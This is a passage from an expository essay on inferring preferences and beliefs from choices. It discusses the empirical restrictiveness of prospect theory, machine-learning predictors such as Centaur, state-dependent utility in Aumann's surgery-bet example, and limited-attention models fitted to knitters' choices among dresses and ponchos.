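The two measures use the same kind of error, so we can compare them directly. A restrictiveness of 0.28 means that prospect theory captures about 72% of the variation in invented data, against 95% in the real data. The 95% is therefore less impressive than it looks, because the theory would have fit fairly well whatever people had said. Expected utility theory is much more restrictive, capturing only 9% of the variation in invented data, but it predicts these choices poorly, capturing only 25% of the variation in the real data.

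The best case for prospect theory is the version without δ. It fits the real data as well as the full theory does, at least to the nearest percentage point, but captures only about half the variation in invented data. So γ seems to describe something real about how people treat probabilities, and on this evidence δ mainly adds flexibility. The theory also becomes harder to fit to invented data when gambles have more outcomes. Its restrictiveness is 0.57 on a set of gambles with three outcomes each and 0.83 on a set with six. (For comparison, one step of reasoning with softmax mistakes, a simple model of the kind that did well in the guessing games, scores 0.97.)

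None of the 25 gambles involves a loss, and the researchers take zero as the reference point. The 95% figure is good evidence for probability weighting but doesn't test loss aversion, or whether anyone can tell where the reference point is when it isn't zero.

### Predicting before seeing the data

Elster might also object that these scores are closer to retrodiction than to prediction. The researchers fitted α, γ and δ to some of the participants, then tested the theory on others who had valued the same gambles. A forecaster facing a new experiment has to choose these values without seeing any of its results.

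Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, tests theories in this position. Instead of fitting the numbers, Einsiedler draws them at random from ranges that earlier research makes plausible, and measures how complete the resulting predictions are on average. The baseline is the midpoint between a gamble's two prizes, which is usually a worse guess than its average payout, so the scores aren't comparable with those above:

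| Theory | Fitted to the experiment | Numbers from earlier research |
|---|---|---|
| Prospect theory | 97% | 64% |
| Expected utility | 62% | 52% |
| Disappointment aversion | 63% | 2% |

Disappointment aversion is another behavioural theory, in which people give extra weight to outcomes worse than the gamble's certainty equivalent. Its results fit Elster's claim. Once fitted, it describes the average answers moderately well, but with earlier estimates it predicts them only about as well as guessing the midpoint would. Prospect theory does much better with earlier estimates, keeping two thirds of its fitted score. Those estimates came largely from a review of 166 papers that included Bruhin and colleagues' paper, so the test isn't fully independent, but a single paper had little weight.

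The 64% probably understates what a forecaster could have achieved. It is the average score of predictions that each used a single random set of numbers. A forecaster could average the predictions first, and with squared errors this can only improve the score. When Einsiedler drew α, γ and δ evenly from wide ranges, the typical prediction was much worse than the midpoint, but the average of all the predictions was 81% complete. Those ranges did reflect some knowledge of behaviour, since they kept γ at or below 1. This rules out underweighting small probabilities and overweighting large ones, which is the reverse of the usual pattern.

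We can try this on the gamble that pays 20 francs with a probability of 95%. In another Zurich experiment in 2006, Bruhin and colleagues found two types of people. For 78% of them, α was 0.90, γ was 0.43 and δ was 0.86. The other 22% treated probabilities almost correctly, and their values were 0.99, 0.95 and 0.91. Prospect theory predicts that the first type will value the gamble at 14.6 francs and the second at 18.7, for an average of 15.5. People in the 2003 experiment valued it at 15.16 francs on average. This is only one gamble, and the two experiments used similar people and methods, but the prediction used none of the 2003 answers.

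So Elster's claim is too strong for average valuations of simple gambles in a laboratory, but it may be right about individuals. Even when fitted, expected utility theory and disappointment aversion predict a particular respondent's answers worse than a method that uses no information about that person, though Einsiedler finds that prospect theory does better than either. Behavioural economics does worse on some other subjects. When Fudenberg and colleagues studied how people try to imitate random sequences, such as coin tosses, the best model they tested was only 24% complete.

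### Learning to predict without starting from a theory

Given enough data, a computer can look for patterns that nobody has put in a theory. Joshua Peterson and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, collected people's choices on nearly 10,000 pairs of gambles, far more than any earlier experiment. They trained neural networks to predict how often people would choose each gamble, then tested the networks on pairs not used in training.

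Some of the networks were built with the structure of an existing theory. One had to multiply a value by a weight, as in prospect theory, but could learn any shape for the two functions. It predicted better than economists' and psychologists' formulas. The most accurate network had no such structure and could let the value of one gamble depend on the other gamble. It needed a lot of data to outperform the more restricted networks, which were more accurate when there was less data.

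The researchers then looked for a simpler model that did nearly as well. They found one that switches between two ways of valuing money and two ways of weighting probabilities, depending on the pair of gambles. Prospect theory therefore seems to be a good approximation whose parameters change with the problem. This helps explain how someone could fit the theory well to each new experiment and still have trouble predicting the next.

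Marcel Binz and colleagues (2025) went much further in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They gave Llama 3.1, a large language model from Meta, additional training on written records of 160 psychology experiments, in which about 60,000 people had made more than 10 million choices. The experiments included choices between gambles as well as tests of memory and learning. The resulting model, Centaur, takes a description of the task and what a person has done so far, and gives a probability for each possible next choice. For people left out of the training, it typically gave a probability of about 64% to the choice they made, compared with about 57% for the psychological models designed for each experiment. It also did well when the researchers changed the story in which a task was presented, or the task itself.

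Critics have mostly questioned whether Centaur is a model of how people think. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues pointed out that it can recall 256 digits in a memory test, while people usually manage about seven. Namazova and colleagues found that when Centaur produces a whole series of choices without a real person's earlier choices as input, its behaviour differs systematically from people's. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the description of a task with an instruction always to give the same answer, and found that Centaur often still predicted the answers people had given to the original task.

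None of this lowers Centaur's score on the people it hadn't seen, so Friedman's as-if defence is reasonable for someone who only wants good predictions, provided the next experiment resembles the earlier ones. But Liu and Ding's result suggests that Centaur was relying partly on regularities in the answers rather than on the task it was given. If so, we should be less confident about its predictions for tasks where those regularities don't hold. Anyone who used it in place of human participants would also have no earlier human choices to give it, and Namazova and colleagues found it unreliable in that situation.

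### When the gambles change

In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022) compared theories with machine learning in new conditions. They used certainty equivalents from many groups of people, many of which had valued different gambles. When they trained and tested each method on the same group, two machine-learning methods usually predicted slightly better than expected utility theory and prospect theory. They then trained the methods on some groups and tested them on others. Because some groups were harder to predict, they divided each error by the lowest error any of the methods achieved when fitted directly to the new group.

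In the middle 90% of these tests, prospect theory's error was between 1.02 and 2.62 times this benchmark. The error of a random forest, one of the machine-learning methods, was between 1.02 and 6.42 times the benchmark. The two transferred equally well at their best, but the random forest's error could be much larger.

The machine-learning methods had trouble mainly with new gambles rather than new people. When Andrews and colleagues used only groups that had valued the same gambles, all the methods transferred about equally well. A random forest predicts by averaging the answers from similar cases in its training data. If the highest answer in that data is 50 francs, it will never predict more than 50, even for a gamble between 200 and 300 francs. Prospect theory's formula applies to prizes of any size, and its prediction, even if wrong, will lie between the two prizes.

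Elster had also attacked statistical models, arguing that they contain so many traps that only a handful of elite practitioners can be trusted to use them well. In *Comment on "Excessive Ambitions" (by Jon Elster)*, the econometrician David Hendry (2009) accepted some of this criticism but thought that economists' statistical work had suffered from too little ambition. Economies have many parts and go through occasional large shifts that people usually don't anticipate. In *Empirical Economic Model Discovery and Theory Evaluation*, Hendry (2011) argues that many features of a good model therefore can't be worked out by prior reasoning, and that fitting an equation chosen in advance limits what economists can discover. He wants automatic methods to search through far more possibilities than a person could.

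Hendry also connects forecast failure with these shifts, and complains that most economic theories do not cover the average levels of the things they describe, let alone why those levels might change. Suppose a bakery sells about 1,000 loaves a week, and a model predicts each week's sales to within 30 loaves from the weather and the price. If a supermarket opens next door and takes 200 of those weekly sales, the model may still be right about the effect of rain, but its forecasts will be about 200 loaves too high every week until someone corrects the average.

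An automatic method could detect the change after a few weeks and adjust, which is a good answer to Elster's complaint that statistical modelling needs rare skill. Such a method is less help with predicting the change itself, and Hendry leaves open why unanticipated shifts occur. His reply doesn't defend behavioural economics either, since prospect theory is also an equation chosen in advance. Andrews and colleagues' results suggest that such equations are still useful when a forecaster knows that conditions will change but has no data from the new ones.

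### Good predictions that leave preferences open

A model can correctly predict that 60% of people will take the $50 instead of tossing the coin, without revealing any individual's preference. Perhaps 60% of people would take the money every time and the rest never would, or perhaps everyone is undecided and takes it 60% of the time. The same prediction about the population is correct in both cases. We could distinguish the two cases by offering the same people the same choice again, but we don't need to do so to predict how many people will take the money.

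Asking people again wouldn't always be enough. Suppose someone consistently values a coin toss for 100 francs or nothing at 40 francs. She may weight the probabilities correctly but care less about each extra franc, with α at 0.76. Or she may care equally about every franc but treat a 50% chance of winning as if it were 40%, with δ at two thirds. A toss for 100 or 50 francs could distinguish these explanations, because she should value it at about 74 francs in the first case and 70 in the second, but this difference is small compared with how much people's answers vary. For the 25 Zurich gambles, the version of prospect theory without δ and the version without α are both 95% complete, although they explain people's caution differently.

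More flexible models tend to make this harder. *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (Akgün and Gerasimou, 2026) warns that a perfect fit may come "at the cost of poor identification", and finds this problem in the limited-attention models discussed in a later section. A neural network that predicts choices directly contains no separate estimate of what people value.

For many purposes this doesn't matter. A company that sells lottery tickets may only want to know how many it will sell next month. But suppose people will pay $10 for a 5% chance of winning $100. Some of them may know they will probably lose and enjoy hoping to win, while others may think they will win more often than they do. If the government requires every ticket to show the odds of winning, the first group will probably go on buying tickets and the second may stop. Last month's sales could have been the same whichever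 group was larger, so a model that predicted those sales perfectly might still be wrong about next month's.

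## A bet on a wife's recovery: separating beliefs from utilities

We can't tell from lottery sales whether buyers misjudge their odds or just enjoy hoping. The economist Robert Aumann (1987) raised a similar problem in *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*. Savage was the statistician whose theory is the standard basis for inferring beliefs from bets. In Aumann's example, a man's wife faces a dangerous operation. He is offered a bet that pays if she survives or one that pays the same amount if she dies, and he prefers the first. He may expect her to live. But money will mean little to him if she dies, so he might prefer that bet even if he thinks she will probably die.

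Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, calls the husband Mr Smith and imagines that he is a surgeon who knows the procedure. Mrs Smith wants to know what he really thinks of her chances, because she may use his opinion to decide whether to have the operation. Predicting his bets would not help her decide.

### How Savage gets a probability from bets

In Savage's theory, a state is a way things could turn out, and an act gives the person some outcome in each state. Savage lists conditions on a person's preferences among acts. Anyone whose preferences meet all these conditions chooses as if she had a probability for each state and a utility for each outcome, and took the act with the highest expected utility.

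The probabilities come from bets with a fixed prize. If she would rather win $100 if it rains than win $100 if her team wins, she must think rain more likely. To put a number on this, we can compare rain with a raffle of 100 equally likely tickets. If she is indifferent between winning the prize when it rains and winning it when any of 70 tickets comes up, her probability of rain is 70%. (Savage doesn't need a real raffle, because he also derives the equally likely events from her preferences.)

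This works only if $100 is worth as much to her when it rains as when it doesn't. Two of Savage's conditions seem to guarantee this. If she prefers one outcome to another, she must still prefer it given any event that matters to her choices. And the event she would rather bet on must not depend on the size of the prize. Baccelli shows how little these conditions guarantee by supposing that Mr Smith values $*x* at *x* if his wife lives, and varying how he would react to her death:

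| Value of $*x* if she dies | His real probability that she survives | What his bets suggest |
|---|---|---|
| √*x* (he becomes cautious) | 50% | it depends on the prize |
| −*x* (he renounces wealth) | 67% | her death is less likely than something impossible |
| the same for every *x* (nothing matters to him) | 50% | she is certain to survive |
| *x*/2 (he enjoys everything less) | 50% | she has a 67% chance |

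The cautious husband breaks the condition about prizes. Suppose he thinks there is a 10% chance that she will survive and be home within a week. With $100 at stake, he would rather bet on that than on her death, since 0.1 × 100 = 10 is more than 0.5 × √100 = 5. With $9 at stake, he would rather bet on her death, since 0.5 × √9 = 1.5 is more than 0.1 × 9 = 0.9. An observer who saw both choices would know that he breaks the condition. An observer could also detect the husband who renounces wealth, because he refuses free money that he would receive only if she died.

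The other two husbands meet all of Savage's conditions, so an observer could not tell from their bets that the inferred probability was wrong. Baccelli describes an election expert in the same position. She expects a candidate to win, but thinks his victory would be so disastrous that no winnings could matter to her afterwards. Anyone who inferred her beliefs from her bets would conclude that he had no chance.

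### Savage's reply

Savage answered by describing the outcomes more fully. "$100 and she is alive" and "$100 and she is dead" are different outcomes, and Mr Smith can value them differently without the value of either depending on the state.

However, Savage's theorem needs preferences among all possible acts, including one that nobody can offer Mr Smith, which gives him "$100 and she is alive" in the states where she dies. Baccelli also objects that describing outcomes this way rules out state-dependent utility, in which an outcome's value depends on the state, before anyone has looked at the evidence. Insurance economists, for example, often assume that the value of money depends on a person's health.

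Savage admitted the problem was serious, but told Aumann, "I am willing to live with it until something better comes along" (quoted in Tsakas 2023, *Belief identification by proxy*).

### The same choices from different beliefs

Suppose that a man would as soon bet on his wife's survival as on her death, whatever the prize. He may think each equally likely and value $*x* at *x* in both states. But he may instead be 80% sure that she will survive, and value $*x* at 0.625*x* if she does and 2.5*x* if she doesn't. Money would then be worth four times as much to him without her, perhaps because the family depends on her salary. A bet that pays $30 if she survives and $10 if she dies has the same expected utility either way:

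- with probabilities of 50% and 50%: 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 10 = 20
- with probabilities of 80% and 20%: 0.8 × (0.625 × 30) + 0.2 × (2.5 × 10) = 20

The same is true of every other bet, because 0.8 × 0.625 and 0.2 × 2.5 both equal 0.5. In general, let *p* be a person's probabilities, *u* her utilities and *q* any other probabilities that are above zero in every state. Then

$$\sum_s p_s\,u_s(x_s) = \sum_s q_s \left(\frac{p_s}{q_s}\,u_s(x_s)\right)$$

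If we replace *p* with *q* and multiply the utilities in each state by *p*/*q*, every act keeps its expected utility, so every choice stays the same. Even if we observed unlimited choices of this kind, they would fit any probability of survival strictly between 0 and 1. In *Expected Utility in 3D*, Baccelli (2021) points out that we could give the same probabilities to everyone who meets Savage's conditions, however differently they behave. A state that seems to have a probability of zero may instead be one in which the person doesn't care what they get.

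Savage's theorem proves that the probabilities are unique, but only if each outcome has the same utility in every state. His conditions ensure that a description with such utilities exists, but not that it is the right one.

An example from Mark Schervish and colleagues, retold in Baccelli's *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (2019), shows that this assumption can't be a neutral default. Suppose a trader thinks that next month a euro is equally likely to be worth $1 or $2, and she cares only about dollars. If the prizes are in dollars, she is equally willing to bet on either exchange rate. If they are in euros, she prefers to bet on the $2 rate, because each euro she wins will then be worth twice as many dollars. An observer who assumes that a dollar is worth the same to her in both states will infer that she gives the $2 rate a probability of 50%, while one who assumes this of a euro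 will infer 67%. To know which is right, an observer has to know which currency she cares about.

The rescaling doesn't change how a person ranks the outcomes within any state that matters to her choices, or how averse to risk she is there. It also leaves the product of probability and utility in each state unchanged, apart from the choice of scale, and that product is usually all we need to predict her choices. If the aim is to predict bets, an economist could therefore reasonably reply that a probability is only part of a formula for describing choices, so Savage's version is as good as any, but this reply doesn't help Mrs Smith.

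The rescaling works because expected utility theory multiplies probabilities by utilities, and different probabilities and utilities can give the same product. Baccelli (2019) argues that theories that combine them differently are less exposed to the problem, and that choices can sometimes identify beliefs under these theories. But Tsakas notes that the problem remains in some of them.

### Attitude to risk and strength of desire

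Even when everyone knows the probabilities, a person's utilities still mix attitude to risk with strength of desire, as with Elster's separating parents. Some of those parents may value each extra hour with the child more than the last. This could be because an afternoon every other weekend is mostly frustrating, while having the child seven days a week instead of six lets a parent plan freely.

Suppose Clara enjoys her child's company in small amounts but soon finds it exhausting. She values a share *t* of the child's time at √*t*, and judges a gamble by the average of these values. David values the same share at *t*², but he dreads losing the child, so he judges a gamble by the average of the fourth roots of his values. Since the fourth root of *t*² is √*t*, the two parents make exactly the same choices between gambles. Both would find equal custody as attractive as a gamble with about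 a 71% chance of full custody and otherwise none. If a court would award full custody to one parent, both would turn down equal custody and go to court only if they thought they had more than about a 71% chance of winning.

Yet losing one day a week from full custody would take away 7% of the value Clara gets from the child's company and 27% of the value David gets. A mediator couldn't tell from the risks they would take in court which of them would miss that day more. Elster admits that nobody can rigorously measure such differences, but thinks it obviously makes sense to talk about them. According to Baccelli, most decision theorists would not ask for more from a measure of utility than a person's choices provide.

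Beliefs are another unknown when we infer preferences from behaviour. Elster thinks that parents who go to court usually do so because they overestimate their chances, not because they love risk. A parent who is 80% sure of winning and one who gives herself a 50% chance but enjoys gambling could both file the same lawsuit.

### Assuming that money is worth the same

The simplest remedy is to assume state-independent utility and choose cases where this is believable. A stranger betting on Mrs Smith's survival would presumably value money equally whether she lived or died. But the people who know most about an event often have a stake in it, and in those cases the assumption can matter a great deal.

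Tsakas gives the example of a woman whose husband is paralysed and may recover within a year. She is indifferent about buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he doesn't recover. If she buys it, she will be $90,000 better off if he is still paralysed and $10,000 worse off if he recovers. Assuming that she is neutral towards risk, her probability of his recovery depends on how much more she values a dollar that she can spend with him in good health:

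| Value of a dollar if he recovers, compared with if he doesn't | Her probability that he recovers |
|---|---|
| the same | 90% |
| three times as much | 75% |
| nine times as much | 50% |

According to *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, assuming state-independence makes the mathematics elegant but greatly limits where the model applies. An observer who can't rule out the other rows of the table can still report the range of probabilities they imply. If a dollar is worth between one and three times as much when he recovers, her probability is between 75% and 90%.

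### Choices with imagined or known odds

Edi Karni and colleagues proposed asking people about bets with imagined odds as well as ordinary bets. Suppose that Mr Smith would be equally happy with a bet that pays $25 if his wife survives and one that pays $100 if she dies. In his choices, a dollar if she survives therefore counts for four times as much as a dollar if she dies. We then ask him to imagine that her chance of survival is exactly 50%, and he says that he would need $50 if she survives to match $100 if she dies. Since the two outcomes are now equally likely, he must value a dollar twice as much if she lives. The remaining factor of two comes from his beliefs, so he thinks survival is twice as likely as death, a probability of 67%. If we had assumed that he values money equally in both cases (state-independent utility), we would have inferred 80%.

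This separates belief from value, but it relies on a choice that he never makes. He has to set aside everything he knows as a surgeon and report accurately what he would do. Karni and David Schmeidler's version of the method also has people compare situations with different odds. Mr Smith might prefer a 90% chance of her survival with no money to a 60% chance with $100,000. That preference makes sense, but no bet could give him the choice, because he can't choose what to believe about her chances. Baccelli concludes that a complete solution has to allow preferences that go beyond choices. Even Karni and Schmeidler's method can't reveal how likely the devastated husband thinks her death is, only that he would be indifferent to money afterwards. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) also uses additional information to recover utility, in the form of a ranking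 of probability distributions over what would happen under each available decision.

Real gambles with known probabilities are easier to offer, and they reveal something about utilities without involving beliefs. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, published in July 2026, examined how much they help in practice. Its model gives each outcome the same utility in every state, so Mr Smith's problem doesn't arise. Even so, choices with unknown probabilities revealed little about beliefs or utilities separately, because a change in one could offset a change in the other. Adding gambles with known probabilities identified the utilities in principle. But in simulations with the same total number of choices, it narrowed the range of plausible utilities by less than 1%, and it didn't identify the beliefs. Outside the simulations, the study's subjects were two language models,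 which chose among insurance claims and bets on urns.

### When the person can affect the outcome

Economists usually avoid offering bets on events that the bettor can influence, because an archer who will win $100 if he misses the target, for example, may miss on purpose. The economist Jacques Drèze, who later published Aumann's and Savage's letters, saw in 1961 that such influence could help identify beliefs.

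Suppose that the archer hits the target 80% of the time when he tries to and 20% of the time when he tries to miss. He is also a bad loser, so a dollar is worth only half as much to him after a miss. This table shows how much each dollar of prize money adds to his expected utility:

| | $1 paid for a hit | $1 paid for a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Trying to hit | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Trying to miss | 0.2 | 0.4 |

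With enough choices between bets, an observer could work out these four numbers, apart from their common scale. If a dollar were worth the same to him after a hit and a miss, both rows would have the same total, because the probabilities of a hit and a miss add up to 1. But the totals are 0.9 and 0.6. Only doubling the numbers for a miss makes them equal, so a dollar must be worth half as much to him after a miss. His probabilities of a hit in the two rows are then 80% and 20%. With only one row, different utilities could explain the same bets if the probabilities were changed to match, but here the same utilities have to fit both rows.

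The calculation assumes that aiming at the target takes no more effort than aiming away from it. Baccelli shows that when utilities also depend on what the person does, the changes in utility and probability can cancel out, leaving choices that look as if neither had changed. The person also needs enough influence over the outcome, and Mr Smith has none because he isn't performing the operation. Without enough influence, the choices identify the probabilities only partially, as Dreze and Rustichini (2000) explain in *State-dependent utility and decision theory*.

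### Betting on something related

Tsakas himself proposes offering bets on a different event, which he calls a proxy. Suppose the paralysed man is in a trial of a new drug, with an equal chance of getting the drug or a placebo. His wife knows these odds but not which he got. She cares very much whether he recovers, but once she knows whether he has, she has no reason to care which pill he took.

We can therefore offer her bets on whether he got the drug that count only if he recovers, and others that count only if he doesn't. Suppose these show that she would think it 60% likely that he had taken the drug if he recovered, and 40% likely if he didn't. If *m* is her probability of recovery with the placebo and *n* her probability with the drug, then

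$$\frac{n}{m} = \frac{0.6}{0.4}, \qquad \frac{1-n}{1-m} = \frac{0.4}{0.6}$$

The solution is *m* = 0.4 and *n* = 0.6, so she gives him a 40% chance of recovering without the drug. We found this from bets alone, without assuming that money is worth the same to her whether or not he recovers.

We still have to assume the drug has no side effects she would mind, and that she revises her beliefs correctly. The method also magnifies small errors. If we had inferred 62% from her bets instead of 60%, the answer would have fallen from 40% to about 35%. If she thought the drug did nothing, we could learn nothing about his chances from her bets.

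### Asking for the probability

The economist Charles Manski argued in 2004 that economists should ask people for their probabilities and combine the answers with data on their choices. Mrs Smith could ask her husband how likely he thinks she is to live. If he truthfully says 50% but bets as if he were 67% sure, we can infer that he values money twice as much if she lives as if she dies.

He may not tell her the truth. He may want to reassure her, or he may never have thought about her chances precisely enough to give a number. Researchers often try to encourage honest answers by paying for accuracy. One common scheme pays $100 × (1 − *e*²), where *e* is the difference between the stated probability and what happens, counting survival as 1 and death as 0. Someone who is neutral towards risk and values money equally in both states does best by stating his true probability. But this payment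 is itself a bet on her survival. If Mr Smith's true probability is 50% and money is worth half as much to him if she dies, he does best by saying 67%. Not paying him avoids this distortion but leaves us with only his word, the kind of evidence that the decision theorist Robert Nau, quoted by Baccelli, calls "unsubstantiated verbal reports".

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) develops a test of whether language models act on the beliefs they report, and its logic also applies to people. If someone acts on the probability he states, then once we know that probability, the information that led him to it shouldn't help us predict his choice. The test still works if he dislikes risk or weights probabilities as in prospect theory, but it assumes that the information affects his choice only through his beliefs. Suppose Mr Smith learns that if his wife survives, she will need expensive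 care. He may still honestly say that she has a 50% chance, but bet more on her survival because he would need the money if she lived. He would then fail the test even though he had reported his belief truthfully.

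## Knitters choosing dresses: inferring preferences from inconsistent choices

Someone choosing a dress to knit has none of Mr Smith's difficulties. She can see the dresses, and how much she likes each one doesn't depend on an uncertain event. But an observer may still be unable to infer her preferences, because her choices may not fit any single ranking of the dresses.

Paola Manzini ran two online experiments with members of Ravelry, a social network for people who knit and crochet. In the first, 277 people, mostly older women, chose from four knitted dresses. Each person chose once from each of the 11 possible sets of two, three or four dresses. In the second, 336 people chose from five ponchos, but only from the 16 possible sets of two, four or five.

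Akgün and Gerasimou analysed these choices in July 2026. They found that 195 of the dress choosers (70%) and 169 of the poncho choosers (50%) made choices that fitted a single ranking perfectly. Random choices would fit one perfectly only once in 864 attempts for dresses and about once in 44,000 for ponchos. They then asked which models of bounded choice could explain the choices of the other 82 dress choosers and 167 poncho choosers, and how much each model would reveal about these people's preferences.

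### Three explanations of the same choices

Suppose that a knitter makes these choices from dresses x, y and z:

| On offer | She takes |
|---|---|
| x or y | x |
| y or z | y |
| x or z | z |
| x, y or z | x |

The first three choices go in a circle, as Ben's choices of drinks did, so no ranking fits them. Akgün and Gerasimou use this example to compare three models.

In shortlisting, which Manzini and Mariotti proposed in 2007, a person discards options that do badly on one criterion and then chooses from the rest by another. Perhaps y and z are much alike but z takes more yarn, so the knitter discards z whenever y is available. She then chooses among the remaining dresses by their looks, and likes z best, then x, then y. She therefore takes z when only x and z are on offer, but takes x when all three are, because she has discarded z in favour of y.

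In the other two models, the knitter has a single ranking but doesn't notice every dress. These models need some rule about attention. Without one, as *Revealed Attentional Interference* (2026) points out, attention alone could explain any set of choices, whatever her preferences, since she might notice only the dress she takes.

Yusufcan Masatlioglu, Daisuke Nakajima and Erkut Ozbay proposed one such rule, called an attention filter, in 2012. Under this rule, removing an option the knitter doesn't notice doesn't change which others she notices. Suppose that she likes x best, then y, then z, but overlooks x when z is the only other dress. She then takes z. When y is there too, she notices x, perhaps because x and y are similar in style, and takes it.

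In the overwhelming-choice model, by contrast, if the knitter notices an option in a large set, she also notices it in any subset that contains it, so only adding options can make her overlook one. Suppose she likes y best, then z, then x, but x is so striking that she overlooks y beside it. When all three are on offer, she notices only x and takes it, but when only x and z are on offer, she notices both and takes z.

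Her favourite is therefore z in the first explanation (at least for looks), x in the second and y in the third. In all, Akgün and Gerasimou list 12 explanations that fit her choices under shortlisting, 11 under the attention-filter model and 6 under the overwhelming-choice model.

### What her choices still reveal

An observer who knows which model is right can learn something. Under the attention-filter model, the important fact is that she takes x from all three dresses but switches to z when y is taken away:

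1. Suppose that she had not noticed y among the three.
2. By the model's rule, she would notice the same dresses after y had gone.
3. With the same dresses in view and the same ranking, she would take x again.
4. She took z instead, so she must have noticed y.
5. She took x with y in view, so she prefers x to y.

All 11 explanations under this model rank x above y, but z can be anywhere in the ranking. She still chooses x when we remove z from the three dresses, so we can't tell whether she had noticed z.

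The overwhelming-choice model leads to a different conclusion. She took x when all three dresses were on offer, so she noticed it then and must also notice it when only x and z are on offer. She took z from that pair, so she prefers z to x in all six explanations.

These conclusions are compatible, since both models allow the ranking z, x, y. But each conclusion depends on its own model. The attention-filter model also allows x to be better than z, and the overwhelming-choice model also allows y to be better than x.

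*A Random Attention Model* (2017) extends the reasoning about attention filters to people who notice different things on different occasions. Suppose someone chooses x 60% of the time when all three dresses are available, but only 40% when y is missing. She must sometimes notice y and still choose x, so she prefers x to y. Under the softmax rule, removing an option always makes the others more likely to be chosen, so the rule cannot produce this pattern.

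### A better fit and a vaguer answer

Even with four dresses, there are about 630 million combinations of a ranking and a pattern of attention. Akgün and Gerasimou searched them with constraint programming, which uses logic to rule out many combinations at once. They also generated 10,000 sets of random choices for each experiment to see how well each model would fit by chance. The studies of gambles used invented data in a similar way to measure restrictiveness.

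The table covers only the people whose choices didn't fit a single ranking. Selten's score is the second column minus the third. The last column gives the average number of explanations left for each person the model fits, after the researchers discarded some by a method described below.

| Items and model | People fitted | Random choosers fitted | Selten's score | Explanations left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
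| Dresses: shortlisting | 5% | 0.8% | 0.04 | 4 |
| Dresses: attention filter | 91% | 37% | 0.55 | 8 |
| Dresses: overwhelming choice | 62% | 35% | 0.27 | 11 |
| Ponchos: shortlisting | 9% | 0.2% | 0.09 | 32 |
| Ponchos: attention filter | 100% | 100% | 0 | 79 |
| Ponchos: overwhelming choice | 62% | 21% | 0.41 | 53 |

The shortlisting figures are for the version in which both criteria are transitive. Without this requirement, the model fits only one more person, but the number of explanations left rises to 32 for dresses and 640 for ponchos.

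The attention-filter model fits every poncho chooser, but it also fits every random chooser, so the fit is not evidence for the model. Akgün and Gerasimou attribute this to the lack of choices from sets of three ponchos. The model's rule concerns removing one option at a time, so without those choices an observer can assume whatever pattern of attention in those sets makes the model fit.

Selten also proposed dividing the two shares instead of subtracting one from the other. Shortlisting does best by that measure in both experiments, because although it fits few people, it fits hardly any random choosers. For ponchos, it is 56 times as likely to fit a person as a random chooser.

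The table leaves out everyone whose choices fitted a single ranking. The ordinary rational choice model fits none of the people who remain, so the table doesn't compare it fairly with the other models. The limited-attention models also fit the consistent people, because each allows for people who notice every option. Across all 277 dress choosers, the attention-filter model's score rises to about 0.61, but rational choice scores 0.70 because it fits almost no random choosers. For ponchos, the overwhelming-choice model scores higher than rational choice, at about 0.60 against 0.50.

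The inconsistent people may also have been trying to follow a single ranking and made a few mistakes, perhaps because looking closely takes effort. Akgün and Gerasimou counted how many choices would have to change to make each person consistent. It was one for 68% of the inconsistent dress choosers, and one or two for 80% of the inconsistent poncho choosers. Random choosers rarely come that close to consistency. Neither limited-attention model passed the same test for anybody, because random choosers too often fit those models perfectly.

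Assuming that knitters make mistakes also gives a more definite answer, with an average of about 1.5 closest rankings for each dress chooser and 1.6 for each poncho chooser. The numbers in the table aren't directly comparable, since two explanations can share a ranking and differ only in what the person noticed. The more definite answer may also be wrong. If a knitter overlooked her favourite dress several times, treating those choices as correct and the others as slips would put the wrong dress at the top. She might also have been indifferent between two dresses and picked one arbitrarily, which could look like a mistake because the analysis allows no ties.

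### Giving people credit for attention

The attention-filter model had an average of 1,932 explanations for each dress chooser it fitted, and almost 351,000 for one poncho chooser. The researchers then discarded an explanation if, in another with the same ranking, the person noticed at least as much in every set and more in at least one. For shortlisting, they favoured explanations in which the two criteria compare more pairs of options. Both rules kept the explanations closer to rational choice.

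This removed more than 99% of the attention-filter explanations for dresses, but it didn't rule out any ranking, because it only compares explanations with the same ranking. In the example with x, y and z, the 11 explanations fall to three, one for each of the rankings x-y-z, x-z-y and z-x-y, so we know no more about the knitter's preferences than before.

Akgün and Gerasimou mention that one could go further and compare explanations with different rankings, though they warn that this could lose information about welfare. In the example, this comparison would eliminate x-z-y. If that is her ranking, she prefers z to y, so she must have overlooked z when she chose y from the two. If her ranking is x-y-z, she could have noticed both dresses and chosen the one she liked more. The two rankings allow equal attention in every other choice.

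But her choices fit both rankings perfectly. An observer who picks x-y-z has chosen to assume that she noticed both dresses, and so to treat y as better for her than z. Favouring explanations closer to rational choice is therefore a normative step, not something we have learned from the data. It may be reasonable, for example if we think a policy should respect people's choices unless there is evidence that they made a mistake.

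Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticise behavioural economists for treating people as if each had a rational agent inside, whose preferences we could find by removing the errors. The knitter may have no settled ranking of y and z to uncover.

An observer could instead defend the assumption of attention as a fact about people, because it is hard to believe that someone with only two dresses to choose from sees just one of them. *On the Welfare (Ir)Relevance of Two-Stage Models* (Freer and Nosratabadi, 2024) shows how much depends on this assumption. Oddly, under shortlisting and limited-attention models, perfectly consistent choices reveal no preferences. Anna, who always took tea over coffee and coffee over juice, may each time have noticed only the drink she took, in which case she could rank the three drinks in any order.

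In experimental data with 45 possible comparisons between options, the rational choice model could be used to infer people's preferences in 63% of the comparisons on average. The best of the four shortlisting and limited-attention models that Freer and Nosratabadi tested gave 2%. When they added the assumption that people always consider at least two options, the figure rose to about 20% whichever model they started from. In *Revealed Preference Analysis Under Limited Attention* (2022), the same economists found that requiring a minimum amount of attention hardly worsened the fit of limited-attention models to people's choices.

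That is good evidence for the assumption in that experiment, but the assumption would rule out our knitter, because if she noticed both dresses in every pair, she would have to prefer x to y, y to z and z to x. The assumption makes consistent people much easier to understand, but it leaves the models unable to explain some of the people they were meant to explain.

### What would be better for her

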